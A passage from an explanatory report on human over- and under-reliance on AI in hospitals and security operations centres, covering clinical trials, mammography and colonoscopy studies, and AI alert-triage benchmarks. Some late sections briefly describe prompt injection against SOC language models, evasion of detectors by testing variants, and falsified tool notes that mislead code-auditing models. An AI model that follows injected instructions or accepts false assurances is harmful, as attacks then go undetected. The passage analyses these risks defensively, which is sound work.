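As a simpler safeguard, many organisations require a person to approve every output. Critics argue that this shifts blame onto people who lack the time or information to catch errors, and that it can make decisions worse. In Radiology Today, the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar says radiologists both over-rely and under-rely on AI. He would rather give people and AI separate tasks or cases than have both read everything.

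*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026), an experiment on 96 physicians, suggests that telling doctors they bear full responsibility for a diagnosis does little to improve accuracy. Doctors told this were right 59.6% of the time, compared with 59.2% for a control group. Telling doctors that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers made their confidence a poorer guide to their accuracy. Doctors who were reminded of their responsibility when they disagreed with the AI were right 71.7% of the time. They also revised their answers more often than the control group, so some of the gain may have come from accepting good advice. The reminder would not have appeared when the doctor and the AI made the same error.

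Defenders of human review reply that clinical decisions involve more than the question the tool answers. *Beyond autonomy* notes that AMIE, a Google DeepMind system, beat primary care doctors on 30 of 32 measures of diagnostic conversation, but in text-only exchanges with no real patients and no clinical responsibility. Someone still has to find out whether the patient can climb the stairs at home, and take responsibility for the decision if it goes wrong. Women in *How should artificial intelligence be used in breast screening?* disagreed about how much human review is enough. Some wanted a person to see every mammogram, while others were content for AI alone to read the very low-risk ones.

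The strongest argument for human review is that it can limit the harm from rare failures. Suppose software that reads 100,000 scans a year normally makes 1,000 errors alone and 1,200 with a reviewer, who sometimes overrules it wrongly. Then a faulty update makes the software wrong on half of all scans. The update causes about 140 errors if reviewers notice within a day but about 960 if nobody notices for a week, so the year's total is higher without review. The kidney model that flagged every infant after a file format change failed this way, and any surgeon would have noticed. An automatic count of alarms would have caught it too. The case for having a person review every output is therefore strongest where failures affect scattered individual patients, because no such count would reveal them.

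An operator's signature is a real check only if the operator has enough time, evidence that did not come from the tool (such as the scan itself or the original server log), and the authority to refuse without first persuading a manager. An analyst who must approve 400 alerts in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each, with no breaks.

Finally, operators must be able to reject an output without penalty. If a hospital questions every doctor who overrules the software but never one who agrees with it, agreeing is safer for the doctor, even one who suspects an error. In the first section's model of the rational operator, such a penalty works like extra effort. Reviewing a sample of agreements as closely as rejections would reduce that pressure. If any of these conditions is missing, the cautious assumption for the loss formula is that the operator will accept every wrong output, until a test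 with seeded errors gives a better figure.

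## Hospitals and clinics

Nearly all the experiments described so far used archived images or written cases, so nobody's health depended on the answers. Trials with real patients are rarer. The best of them tested an AI that checks clinicians' notes in the background, one that sorts mammograms for radiologists and one that interviews patients before they see a doctor.

### A background checker in Kenya

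Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and often has no senior doctor to ask. In January 2025, Penda gave some of its officers AI Consult, a tool that uses the language model GPT-4o to check their notes for mistakes during the visit.

The tool runs whenever an officer finishes one part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, and moves on. If it finds nothing wrong, a green tick appears. A moderate concern produces a yellow bell, which the officer can open or ignore. A serious one produces a red pop-up, which the officer has to acknowledge but need not act on. Penda chose this timing after trying two others, according to Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Officers had to request advice from an earlier version, and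 used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda then tried running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then officers had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back.

In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose, who seemed to have a cold. The AI tool displayed a yellow alert to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri finds the tool's advice helpful about half the time.

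In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a generative AI decision support tool and enrolled about 9,700 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, need for emergency care, missed diagnoses and death. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

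Adjusting for differences between officers and clinics reversed the result, giving 23% lower odds of failure with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The reversal probably occurred because the clinics contributed unequally to the two groups. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the tool group but only 9% in the control group. Even the adjusted difference could easily be due to chance.

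Officers with the tool kept better records. Kenyan family doctors who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to rate the diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of the notes highly when the officer had used it. But the tool made no clear difference to antibiotic use in patients with a fever, malaria prescribing, or the diagnosis of high blood pressure and malnutrition. It cost four cents a patient, less than the 15 cents the tool group saved on antibiotics.

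### Fewer errors, similar outcomes

An earlier study at 15 of these clinics had more favourable results. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool, and had 108 physicians rate the notes from a sample of those visits. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. About a week later, 3.8% of their patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other officers' patients, but this difference could be due to chance. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and employed several of its authors. The ratings were noisy, since two physicians reading the same notes agreed only modestly more often than chance on whether they contained an error.

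The two studies are compatible. The first implies about 55 fewer diagnostic errors per 1,000 visits. If one in 20 of those errors led to a treatment failure within two weeks, preventing them would reduce failures from 20 to about 17 per 1,000 patients. The trial had enough patients to detect a fall to 10, but not to 17. One of its authors told NPR, in the story Michigan Public carried, that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

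Many primary care patients also have conditions that clear up by themselves, as another trial author points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. A wrong diagnosis may do these patients no harm. If Njeri had sent the baby home, he would probably have got over his cold and counted as a success. Two weeks is also too short for some benefits to appear.

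A less favorable explanation is that the tool improved the notes more than the care. The physicians in the earlier study saw only the notes, so they couldn't tell whether an officer had failed to ask a question or just hadn't written it down. By the end, officers with the tool were writing about 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 for the others. This explanation would fit the finding that the largest reduction, 32%, was in history-taking errors. It would also fit the later trial, in which 76% of the feverish patients checked received antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it.

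### What officers did with red alerts

In the Kenyan trial, officers seem to have neglected good advice far more often than they followed bad advice. Agweyu and colleagues' expert panel reviewed 1,000 cases with red alerts. It judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of cases and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of these decisions unjustified.

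These figures put a lower limit on under-reliance. Officers fully followed the advice in 195 cases, and the advice was neutral or worse in 82. Even if the panel had considered the officer's decision unjustified in all 277, 439 unjustified decisions would remain in which an officer did not fully follow advice that the panel thought safe. Some of those officers may have had good reasons that the panel, working from records, couldn't see. One officer in the earlier study complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting everything.

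Over-reliance on this tool would mostly mean trusting a green tick, which the review of red alerts could not detect. In the earlier study, physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the final check of the diagnosis was red, 35% where it was yellow and 20.5% where it was green. The colours are clearly informative, but an officer who treats green as confirmation of the diagnosis would be wrong about one time in five, by those physicians' standards.

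### Sorting mammograms in Sweden

A wrong "low risk" score can do more damage when software sorts cases than when it checks them in the background, because sorting moves human attention away from some patients. MASAI, a randomised trial of almost 106,000 Swedish women, tested this kind of sorting in breast screening. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and helped radiologists find suspicious areas. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

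*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. The figures for cancers found and workload come from earlier analyses that Sánchez summarises. Interval cancers are those that screening missed and that were diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening.

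| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | – |

These are the best results for any AI in this section, though some coverage has overstated them. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the difference in interval cancers as a 12% reduction. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial showed only that AI-supported reading did not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, the margin set in its protocol.

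Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but that group had only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been found within two years. Some were probably dangerous cancers found one screening round early, and others might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure how many there were of each kind, or whether fewer women died.

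The design limited the harm from over-reliance. The software could not clear a woman by itself, because a radiologist read every mammogram. A second radiologist also read any mammogram that received the software's highest score, so scoring a healthy woman's scan too high mainly added reading time.

The main risk is with cancers that score below 10, because only one radiologist reads them, probably knowing that the software rated them as lower risk. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that the version used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. In Taib and colleagues' study, readers found far fewer of the cancers the software had missed when they could see its output. The same could have happened in MASAI, which did not measure how often it did.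 Screening with AI still caught a larger share of cancers overall than screening without it, so any such losses were smaller than the gains.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. The AI acted as a third reader, and if its score passed a threshold, the mammogram went to a consensus meeting even when both radiologists had cleared it. Because the first two readers could not be reassured by the AI's result, this design removes the main way they could over-rely on it, but it saves no reading time.

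### Loss of skill

Clinicians who work with AI for long enough may become worse at working without it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI software marks possible growths on the screen.

Four Polish centres introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study that compared colonoscopies done there without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

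The study cannot establish that the software caused the fall, because it compared different patients at different times and did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which affects how much they find. An outside expert quoted in Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds* notes that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, so busier doctors may have searched less carefully. He also doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they behaved differently when the software was unavailable.

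The fall in detection is harder to attribute to differences between the patients because the share of men rose from 38% to 45%. Men were more likely to have adenomas, so detection should have risen. However, the number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change, and these are the adenomas that matter most for preventing cancer.

A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% afterwards. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, that final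 rate was no better than the rate before AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* reports a similarly reassuring signal in another colonoscopy study.

The Norwegian trial is better designed, but it doesn't rule out the Polish result. The software never helped the experienced doctors, so they had little reason to depend on it. The trial also excluded growths under 5 mm, where a loss of skill might show first. Its confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland.

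Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they didn't, a gain of 8 points. If the 6-point Polish fall is real and lasting, a hospital comes out ahead when it uses the software for more than 6 / (8 + 6), or 43%, of its colonoscopies. A hospital that uses it for all of them comes out well ahead while the software works, but if it fails, all the hospital's doctors will be worse at finding adenomas at the same time.

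In Kenya, officers may even have learned from AI Consult. Among those who could see its output, the share of visits in which a first check came up red fell from 45% to 35% over the study, while it stayed between 45% and 50% among those who could not. Some of the drop may be due to officers learning to write down what the tool checks for.

### A chatbot that doctors did not visibly copy

The experiments on planted errors suggest that doctors often adopt an AI's conclusions, but one trial with real patients found no sign of this. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a chatbot that interviews patients and sends the specialist a report with their history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The trial involved 2,069 participants and 111 specialists at two Chinese medical centres. Consultations were 28.7% shorter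 (3.1 minutes instead of 4.4) after patients used the chatbot on their own.

If the specialists had copied the reports, their notes on these patients should have looked different from their notes on patients who had not used the chatbot. A classifier did little better than chance at telling the two sets apart. The researchers also compared history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests and treatment separately and found no significant difference.

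This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but weak evidence of how doctors respond to wrong advice. The chatbot's diagnoses agreed with the doctor's in 66.7% of cases, and in most of the rest the doctor had recorded nothing to compare. A doctor who copies a correct diagnosis writes the same note as one who reaches it independently. If the chatbot were wrong in 3% of cases and doctors always followed it, only about 3% of the notes would change, probably too few for a classifier to detect. The specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading each report, which left little time to question it.

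### Injuries: what is established and what is alleged

To show that misplaced trust in an AI injured a patient, an investigator has to know what the software displayed, whether that output was wrong and whether the clinician acted on it. The investigator also has to judge whether the clinician would have done better without the software. Public records seldom contain all of this.

The most serious allegations concern the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The company Acclarent announced in 2021 that the system would use AI. According to *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by Tuoi Tre News, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the three years or so before AI was added. Since then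 it has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events.

The later reports describe injuries to at least 10 people between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly after the system allegedly gave surgeons wrong information about where their instruments were. Two patients who had strokes are suing and allege that the AI contributed to their injuries. Acclarent denies the allegations. Its owner, Integra LifeSciences, says no credible evidence links the system or its AI to any injury, and that the reports show only that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong. Reuters could not verify the patients' claims.

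The rise in reports cannot settle the dispute. Reports could have increased because more surgeons were using the system, and nobody has published the number of operations. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports of one incident, and it warns that reports alone cannot establish blame. If the allegations are true, over-reliance is especially dangerous in this surgery, because a surgeon who cannot see the artery has little to check the screen against and may injure the patient within seconds.

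The other documented cases involve less harm or a different kind of failure.

| Case | Established | Alleged or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Medtronic heart monitors | The FDA received at least 16 reports of missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic accepts that its device missed one. | What happened in the other cases. None of the reports mentions an injury. |
| Sonio Detect, for ultrasound scans in pregnancy | The FDA received a report that the software mislabelled parts of the fetus. | Whether it did. The report mentions no harm, and the manufacturer says it does not indicate a safety issue. |
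| An infant at a Penda clinic, 2025 | The infant died. AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the infant's breathing. | Whether the clinician saw them. At the time, the system did not display red alerts reliably. |

The infant's death is one of seven patient safety reports that Korom and colleagues describe among patients whose clinicians had the tool. In two other cases, its alerts would probably have prevented or reduced harm if the clinician had seen or followed them. In three more, the tool missed the problem, such as a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy. Reviewers found no case in which its advice created a new risk.

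A young adult with chest pain also died after seeing a clinician in the group without the tool. The software was running in the background and had raised several red alerts that the clinician could not see. A hospital running a silent trial needs a plan for handling such alerts.

None of these cases shows that a clinician injured a patient by following a wrong output. Such injuries could still be common without being reported, because when the software and the doctor miss the same bleed, it looks like an ordinary missed diagnosis and nobody has much reason to report the software.

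Fear of lawsuits may worsen doctors' over-reliance on AI. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with an AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice case.

### Signs that a deployment is going wrong

The deployment at Penda's clinics started badly but improved. Managers tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. At first this was 35% to 40% whether or not officers could see the alerts, so the alerts were changing very little. Penda then made the software faster, coached officers and showed them how they ranked against their colleagues. The share fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

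A hospital can look for several other signs in its own records:

- Advice arrives after the decision. AI Consult slowed down when many officers used it at once, and some officers wrote up their notes after the patient had already collected the medicine.
- Alerts multiply. During testing at Penda, acknowledging one red alert could trigger another check and another red alert. Staff who meet this often enough will start clicking without reading.
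- The average improves while a few people stop engaging. The typical Penda officer left fewer and fewer alerts unresolved, but the officers who ignored the most got worse towards the end.
- Someone resolves every alert. About 4% of the advice with red alerts in the later trial was unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, so an officer who obeys 100 of them will probably follow about four pieces of bad advice. Ranking staff by how few alerts they leave unresolved, as Penda did, may encourage this.
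- The notes get better but the prescriptions stay the same.
- Scores shift after an update. The newer version of the mammography software gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. A clinic that sorts patients by score needs to recheck its threshold after such a change.
- Clinicians find less on days when the software is off than they did before it arrived. A hospital can only detect this if it measured their unaided performance before switching the software on.

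## Security operations centres

A security operations centre that trusts its software too much can go a long time without realising it, because an intruder whose alert an analyst has closed will try to stay hidden and may do so for months. In a hospital, a missed bleed usually becomes apparent within hours because the patient gets worse.

### From alert to containment

Most SOCs divide the work into tiers. Detection software raises an alert when network activity matches a known attack or departs from the usual pattern. A tier-1 analyst triages the alert by looking up the addresses and accounts involved, then closes it as harmless or passes it on. Tier-2 analysts investigate the remaining alerts and decide on containment, which means cutting off the attacker, for example by isolating a machine from the network or disabling an account.

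*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou) describes how a university SOC, where students do the tier-1 work, handled one alert. On 19 November 2025, a detection rule raised an alert that a computer was contacting a server linked to a known backdoor. An AI assistant, which could search and write but not take action, pulled the connection logs and looked up the destination on VirusTotal, a service that combines results from many security scanners. Of 95 scanners, 17 flagged the domain name, but none flagged the IP address behind it. The assistant traced the connection to a device and its owner, concluded that the machine was probably compromised, and recommended isolating it and blocking the domain.

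The researchers worked as entry-level analysts and handled eight tickets both by hand and with the assistant. The assistant cut the average time by about 40%. Whichever method came second had an advantage, because the researcher had already seen the ticket. On first attempts, a ticket took about 16 minutes by hand and 10 with the assistant, but the two figures come from different sets of four tickets.

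Most SOCs cannot spend even ten minutes on each alert. Enterprises face more than 3,000 alerts a day, and in many organisations nearly half go uninvestigated, according to *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026). At ten minutes each, 3,000 alerts would fill more than 60 eight-hour shifts.

Because of this backlog, an AI tool can be an improvement without being very good, since the alternative is that nobody reads the alerts. A team that left a random half of its alerts unread would miss about half of all real attacks, even if its analysts judged the rest correctly. Teams probably miss fewer than that, because they mostly skip the alerts that look least serious. The safest place to start using AI is on the unread alerts, where a wrong dismissal replaces no human check. The same tool could do real harm if its verdicts replaced reviews that analysts were doing well.

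### Where AI advises and where it acts

*Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses 892 Reddit posts about language models in security work, written between December 2022 and September 2025. The posts describe AI in both roles at most stages of the work.

| Stage | AI advises | AI acts |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Gathers context and proposes a verdict | Closes low-impact alerts and passes on only the unusual ones |
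| Investigation | Connects logs and suggests explanations | Runs the whole investigation and reports a conclusion |
| Containment | Recommends steps for a person to approve | Isolates machines and disables accounts |

Only five posts described handing whole classes of routine work to AI. In one of them, a self-described security chief described a system that judged an incident's severity, then isolated machines or disabled accounts by itself. Of 47 opinions on letting AI act without supervision, 41 were negative. One practitioner advised treating the AI like an intern, who may gather information and flag problems but should not touch anything critical. Posters had mostly adopted AI for work that is easy to check, such as scripts, search queries and reports. Triage and incident response made up 18% of the adopted uses.

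Nath and colleagues could not verify who the posters were, and people who discuss AI on Reddit are probably more enthusiastic about it than most analysts. The posts also stop in September 2025, so practitioners may give today's stronger models more freedom.

### The hidden error and the visible one

Closing an alert about a real attack as harmless usually ends the investigation. Unless something else raises an alarm, the intruder can keep copying data or preparing to encrypt the organisation's files for ransom. The opposite error, such as isolating a critical server or blocking a business partner over harmless activity, is discovered at once because the people affected complain.

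One Reddit poster was delighted with an AI tool that reduced half a million alerts and events a month to between one and three relevant alerts a day. That meant the tool was setting aside more than 16,000 items a day. Although the poster would have noticed if the tool passed on a useless alert, they had little chance of noticing an attack among the items it set aside.

Many tools escalate an alert only if they estimate more than a 50% chance of an attack, which treats closing a real alert and escalating a harmless one as equally bad. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) instead assumes that closing a real alert is ten times as bad. By the threshold formula given earlier, an analyst should then see any alert with at least a 9% chance of being real.

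Practitioners disagree about how much containment to automate. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. One analyst considered delay the greater danger, since an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. Another thought automated actions were too risky. They may have had different actions in mind, so it helps to sort containment steps by what happens if they are taken wrongly.

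| Step | Undoing it | Harm if it was a mistake | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine a file or email | Minutes | Someone waits for it | Automatic |
| End a login session | The user logs in again | A nuisance | Automatic |
| Disable one employee's account, or isolate a laptop | Minutes, if someone is on call | One person cannot work | Automatic, with someone on call |
| Disable an account that other software depends on | Minutes, plus any restarts | Services stop | Approval first |
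| Isolate a critical server | Minutes to reconnect | Lost sales or cancelled appointments | Approval first |
| Block a partner's domain | Minutes | Failed orders and payments | Approval first |
| Wipe a machine | Impossible without a copy | Lost data and evidence | Two approvals, after making a copy |

Most of these steps take only minutes to undo, but they can still do serious harm in the meantime. The defaults also depend on the organisation. A hospital would want approval before disabling the account of the only surgeon on duty.

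Waiting for approval is also dangerous if an attacker is encrypting files at three in the morning and the approver is asleep. The SOC can agree in advance on what evidence would justify letting the software isolate a particular server without approval. It can also let the software take a narrower step, such as cutting the server's connection to the internet while keeping it available on the internal network.

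Well-documented incidents from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find because companies seldom publish what their triage software displayed before a breach. Most practitioners' stories are about visible errors. A SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues that a language model kept flagging the company's nightly backups as data theft because they were large encrypted transfers at an odd hour. A Reddit poster whose team had replaced its older automation with an AI tool said they spent nearly four times as much effort correcting the tool as dealing with incidents. If hidden errors rarely come to light, the shortage of stories about missed attacks is weak evidence that few attacks are missed.

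### Reviews that lapse

Thurner and colleagues asked participants to rate five risks of using language models in a SOC: invented information, bias, declining performance over time, leaks of sensitive data and over-reliance. Over-reliance received the highest rating in almost all the interviews, mainly because it could let an attack through. One security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks", whereas earlier research on SOCs had found analysts preoccupied with false alarms.

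Participants blamed over-reliance mostly on people, and named seven causes:

- Analysts with little expertise trust suggestions more than senior colleagues do.
- Constant use weakens the ability to check independently.
- As trust grows, people drift towards accepting output uncritically.
- Time pressure makes the AI's answer an attractive shortcut.
- Burnout and fatigue leave less energy for critical thought.
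- A wrong answer can come with a coherent explanation.
- Analysts feel less accountable for a decision they share with an AI.

Training might help with the first cause but does nothing about the workload.

A SOC manager described how these causes could combine. People find that the tool works in daily life, then that it works in their job too. One day they skip the review because that is easier, then they skip it again, until the AI is making more and more of the decisions "and we are not even noticing it". The manager was predicting this rather than describing something they had seen, although a few participants admitted that they don't always check the output.

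Neither practitioner study measured how often analysts accept a wrong verdict. The interviewers also supplied the five risks and defined over-reliance as "excessive dependence", which encourages a high rating. The interviews are better evidence about which safeguards SOCs have. Nearly all the participants mentioned letting the model look up relevant documents and records before answering, but only one reported doing so. Such a lookup might have given the model information about the nightly backups.

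### Tests of AI triage

*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) measured how much the process around a model affects its verdicts. It paired an invented alert that said only "Suspicious behaviour" with two half-hour sets of logs from the same web server. One set covered an attack that included repeated attempts to guess a password, and the other covered a quiet period.

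In the simple version, the model gave a verdict based on the alert and a summary of network activity. In the structured version, the model first chose searches from a short list and could add one of its own. A program ran them, and the model summarised the results. A fresh call to the same model then judged the summary and could trigger one more round of searching. Four small models, some now old, each ran 100 times on each set of logs.

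| | Malicious | Harmless | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, simple version | 0 | 136 | 264 |
| Attack, structured version | 370 | 7 | 23 |
| No attack, simple version | 0 | 177 | 223 |
| No attack, structured version | 2 | 226 | 172 |

Without the structure, the models never identified the attack. Most of their verdicts were "uncertain", though, and an uncertain alert can still go to a person. Calling the attack "harmless" is the dangerous error, and the structure cut it from 136 runs to 7. Even with the structure, the models would have sent 174 of the 400 quiet runs to an analyst. GPT-5-mini identified the attack every time but was uncertain about every quiet run, so it would have saved the analysts no work. Because the runs repeated a single attack, they show how consistent the models are but not how many kinds of attack they can recognise.

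A larger test found that searching for evidence isn't enough if the model misreads an empty result. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) built ALERT-BENCH, which replays recorded activity from a company network and lets an AI search it. They tested GPT-4.1, an older model, on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from a staged attack, and organised its work in five common ways. The best setup dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst dismissed 70.2%.

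Many of these dismissals followed searches that returned nothing. One method, in which each result guided the next search, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when it retrieved no records and 30.3% when it retrieved some. An empty result may only mean that the model searched in the wrong place. Asking the model to review its own work introduced more errors than it fixed. One form of self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong, and another corrected 25 but changed 132 to wrong.

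Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system that separates the roles among three AI agents. The first gathers evidence and commits to a verdict. The second sees the evidence but not the first agent's reasoning, and challenges the verdict. The third decides, and needs stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. This system missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and sent 230 alerts to analysts, only 12 of which were harmless. In a real SOC, with one attack per thousand alerts, the same error rates would make about 12 in 13 escalations false.

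The 3.1% also comes almost entirely from noisy activity. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two kinds of website scanning, in which an attacker tries many addresses to see what responds. The other five alerts mattered most, and the system missed four of them, including one of the two in which the intruder gained administrator privileges. Five alerts are too few to estimate a miss rate.

The share of attacks a tool misses can differ from the share of alerts it wrongly dismisses, because some attacks set off more alerts than others. Analysts will probably discover an attack that sets off 225 alerts even if the tool dismisses 40% of them, but if an attack sets off only one alert and the tool dismisses it, no other alert will reveal the attack.

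On a second network, the system missed one of 20 attack alerts. Its search had returned only the original alert, and all three agents agreed to close it. On a smaller set of alerts, the same design caught 93% of the attack alerts with one small model and 9% with another, so a SOC that changes the model needs to test again. Neither study included analysts, so the results estimate the tool's error rate but not the chance that a person would accept the error.

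### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue, the loss of attention that follows a long run of mostly false alarms, is a common cause of the under-reliance described earlier. When nobody opens an alert about a real attack, that also counts as under-reliance, because the software was right and nobody acted on it, even if the reason was a shortage of staff rather than distrust.

The best-known example is the American retailer Target, from which attackers stole about 40 million payment card numbers in late 2013. Target's detection software had raised alarms about the attackers' malware while there was still time to limit the theft. The company later said its staff had looked at the activity and decided it did not need immediate follow-up. The software could also have deleted the malware automatically, but the security team had reportedly switched that function off. People often cite the case as an example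 of alert fatigue, but the record would look much the same if an attentive analyst had misjudged the alert.

Most practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed wanted AI tools to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. This makes sense for a single alert, since a missed attack does much more harm than a false alarm. But frequent false alarms also tire analysts, which leads them to dismiss real attacks. The SOC has to consider how many analysts are available when it sets the alert threshold.

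Removing a known source of false alarms is better than asking analysts to be patient with it, but every exception creates a possible blind spot. If the company with the nightly backups told its tool to ignore all large encrypted transfers after midnight, a thief could copy data at that hour without triggering an alert. Limiting the exception to one server and one destination would make such a theft much harder to hide.

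### When someone is looking for the blind spot

Past accuracy is weaker evidence of future accuracy in security than in medicine, because attackers look for a tool's blind spots and may be able to buy the same product and practise on it in private.

Suppose a detector catches 99% of the variations an attacker might try, and each variation has an independent 1% chance of getting through. An attacker who tests 300 of them privately will find at least one that works with probability

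1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

An attacker with a copy of the detection tool can test variations of an attack against it and use one that evades it, so the security operations centre (SOC) sees only that one. Real variations are not independent, and an attacker may not have a copy of the tool, so the true chance of finding one that evades detection could be much lower than a simple calculation would give. Still, an analyst who trusts the detector because it has caught 99 attacks in 100 may be relying on it against an attack chosen because it evades detection.

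A clean record is also harder to interpret when the adversary is trying not to be seen. A quiet month may mean nobody attacked, or somebody did and the tool missed it. Planted test attacks help tell the two apart, provided they include methods the tool has not already been shown to catch well.

Language models add another weakness. An attacker may be able to put instructions in an email or web request that the model later examines, a technique known as prompt injection. The interviewers' list of risks did not include these attacks, but many participants raised them.

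Attackers can also exploit the safeguards. They can trigger many false alarms to tire the analysts and hide the real one, and they may get automatic containment to shut off a critical server by faking signs of infection on it. Limiting how many machines the software can isolate in an hour, and listing systems it may never isolate without human approval, would keep such an attack from stopping the whole organisation.

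### One tool relying on another

SOCs increasingly feed one tool's output into another. A scanner reports on a file, a language model summarises the report and the logs, and an analyst reads the summary. If the scanner wrongly reports the file as clean, the error can pass through both the model and the analyst.

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested this kind of deference in AI models that look for security flaws in code. The models received notes from a separate analysis tool. The researchers falsified some of these notes, marking either a missing safety check as present (a false assurance) or an existing check as missing (a false alarm). Compared with true notes about the same code, false assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, while false alarms never significantly lowered accuracy.

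In its answers, one model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When the researchers asked it to verify each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. This suggests that the model could identify most false assurances but usually didn't check for them unless asked. The mammogram readers described earlier also coped better with the software's false alarms than with its misses.

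Telling the models to treat the notes as unverified did not reliably help. Checking each claim in a separate step, then showing the model which claims the code contradicted, worked better. When the notes contained false assurances, this raised one model's detection of real flaws from 54% to 66%. A second model gained half as much, which could have been chance.

These experiments involved code rather than alerts, so the size of the effect in a SOC is unknown. The university's backdoor alert illustrates the danger. If the assistant had looked up only the numerical address, it would have found that none of 95 scanners had flagged it. A summary saying so would have sounded like 95 independent opinions that the address was safe, even though many of the scanners may have had no information about it.

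## Police and public safety

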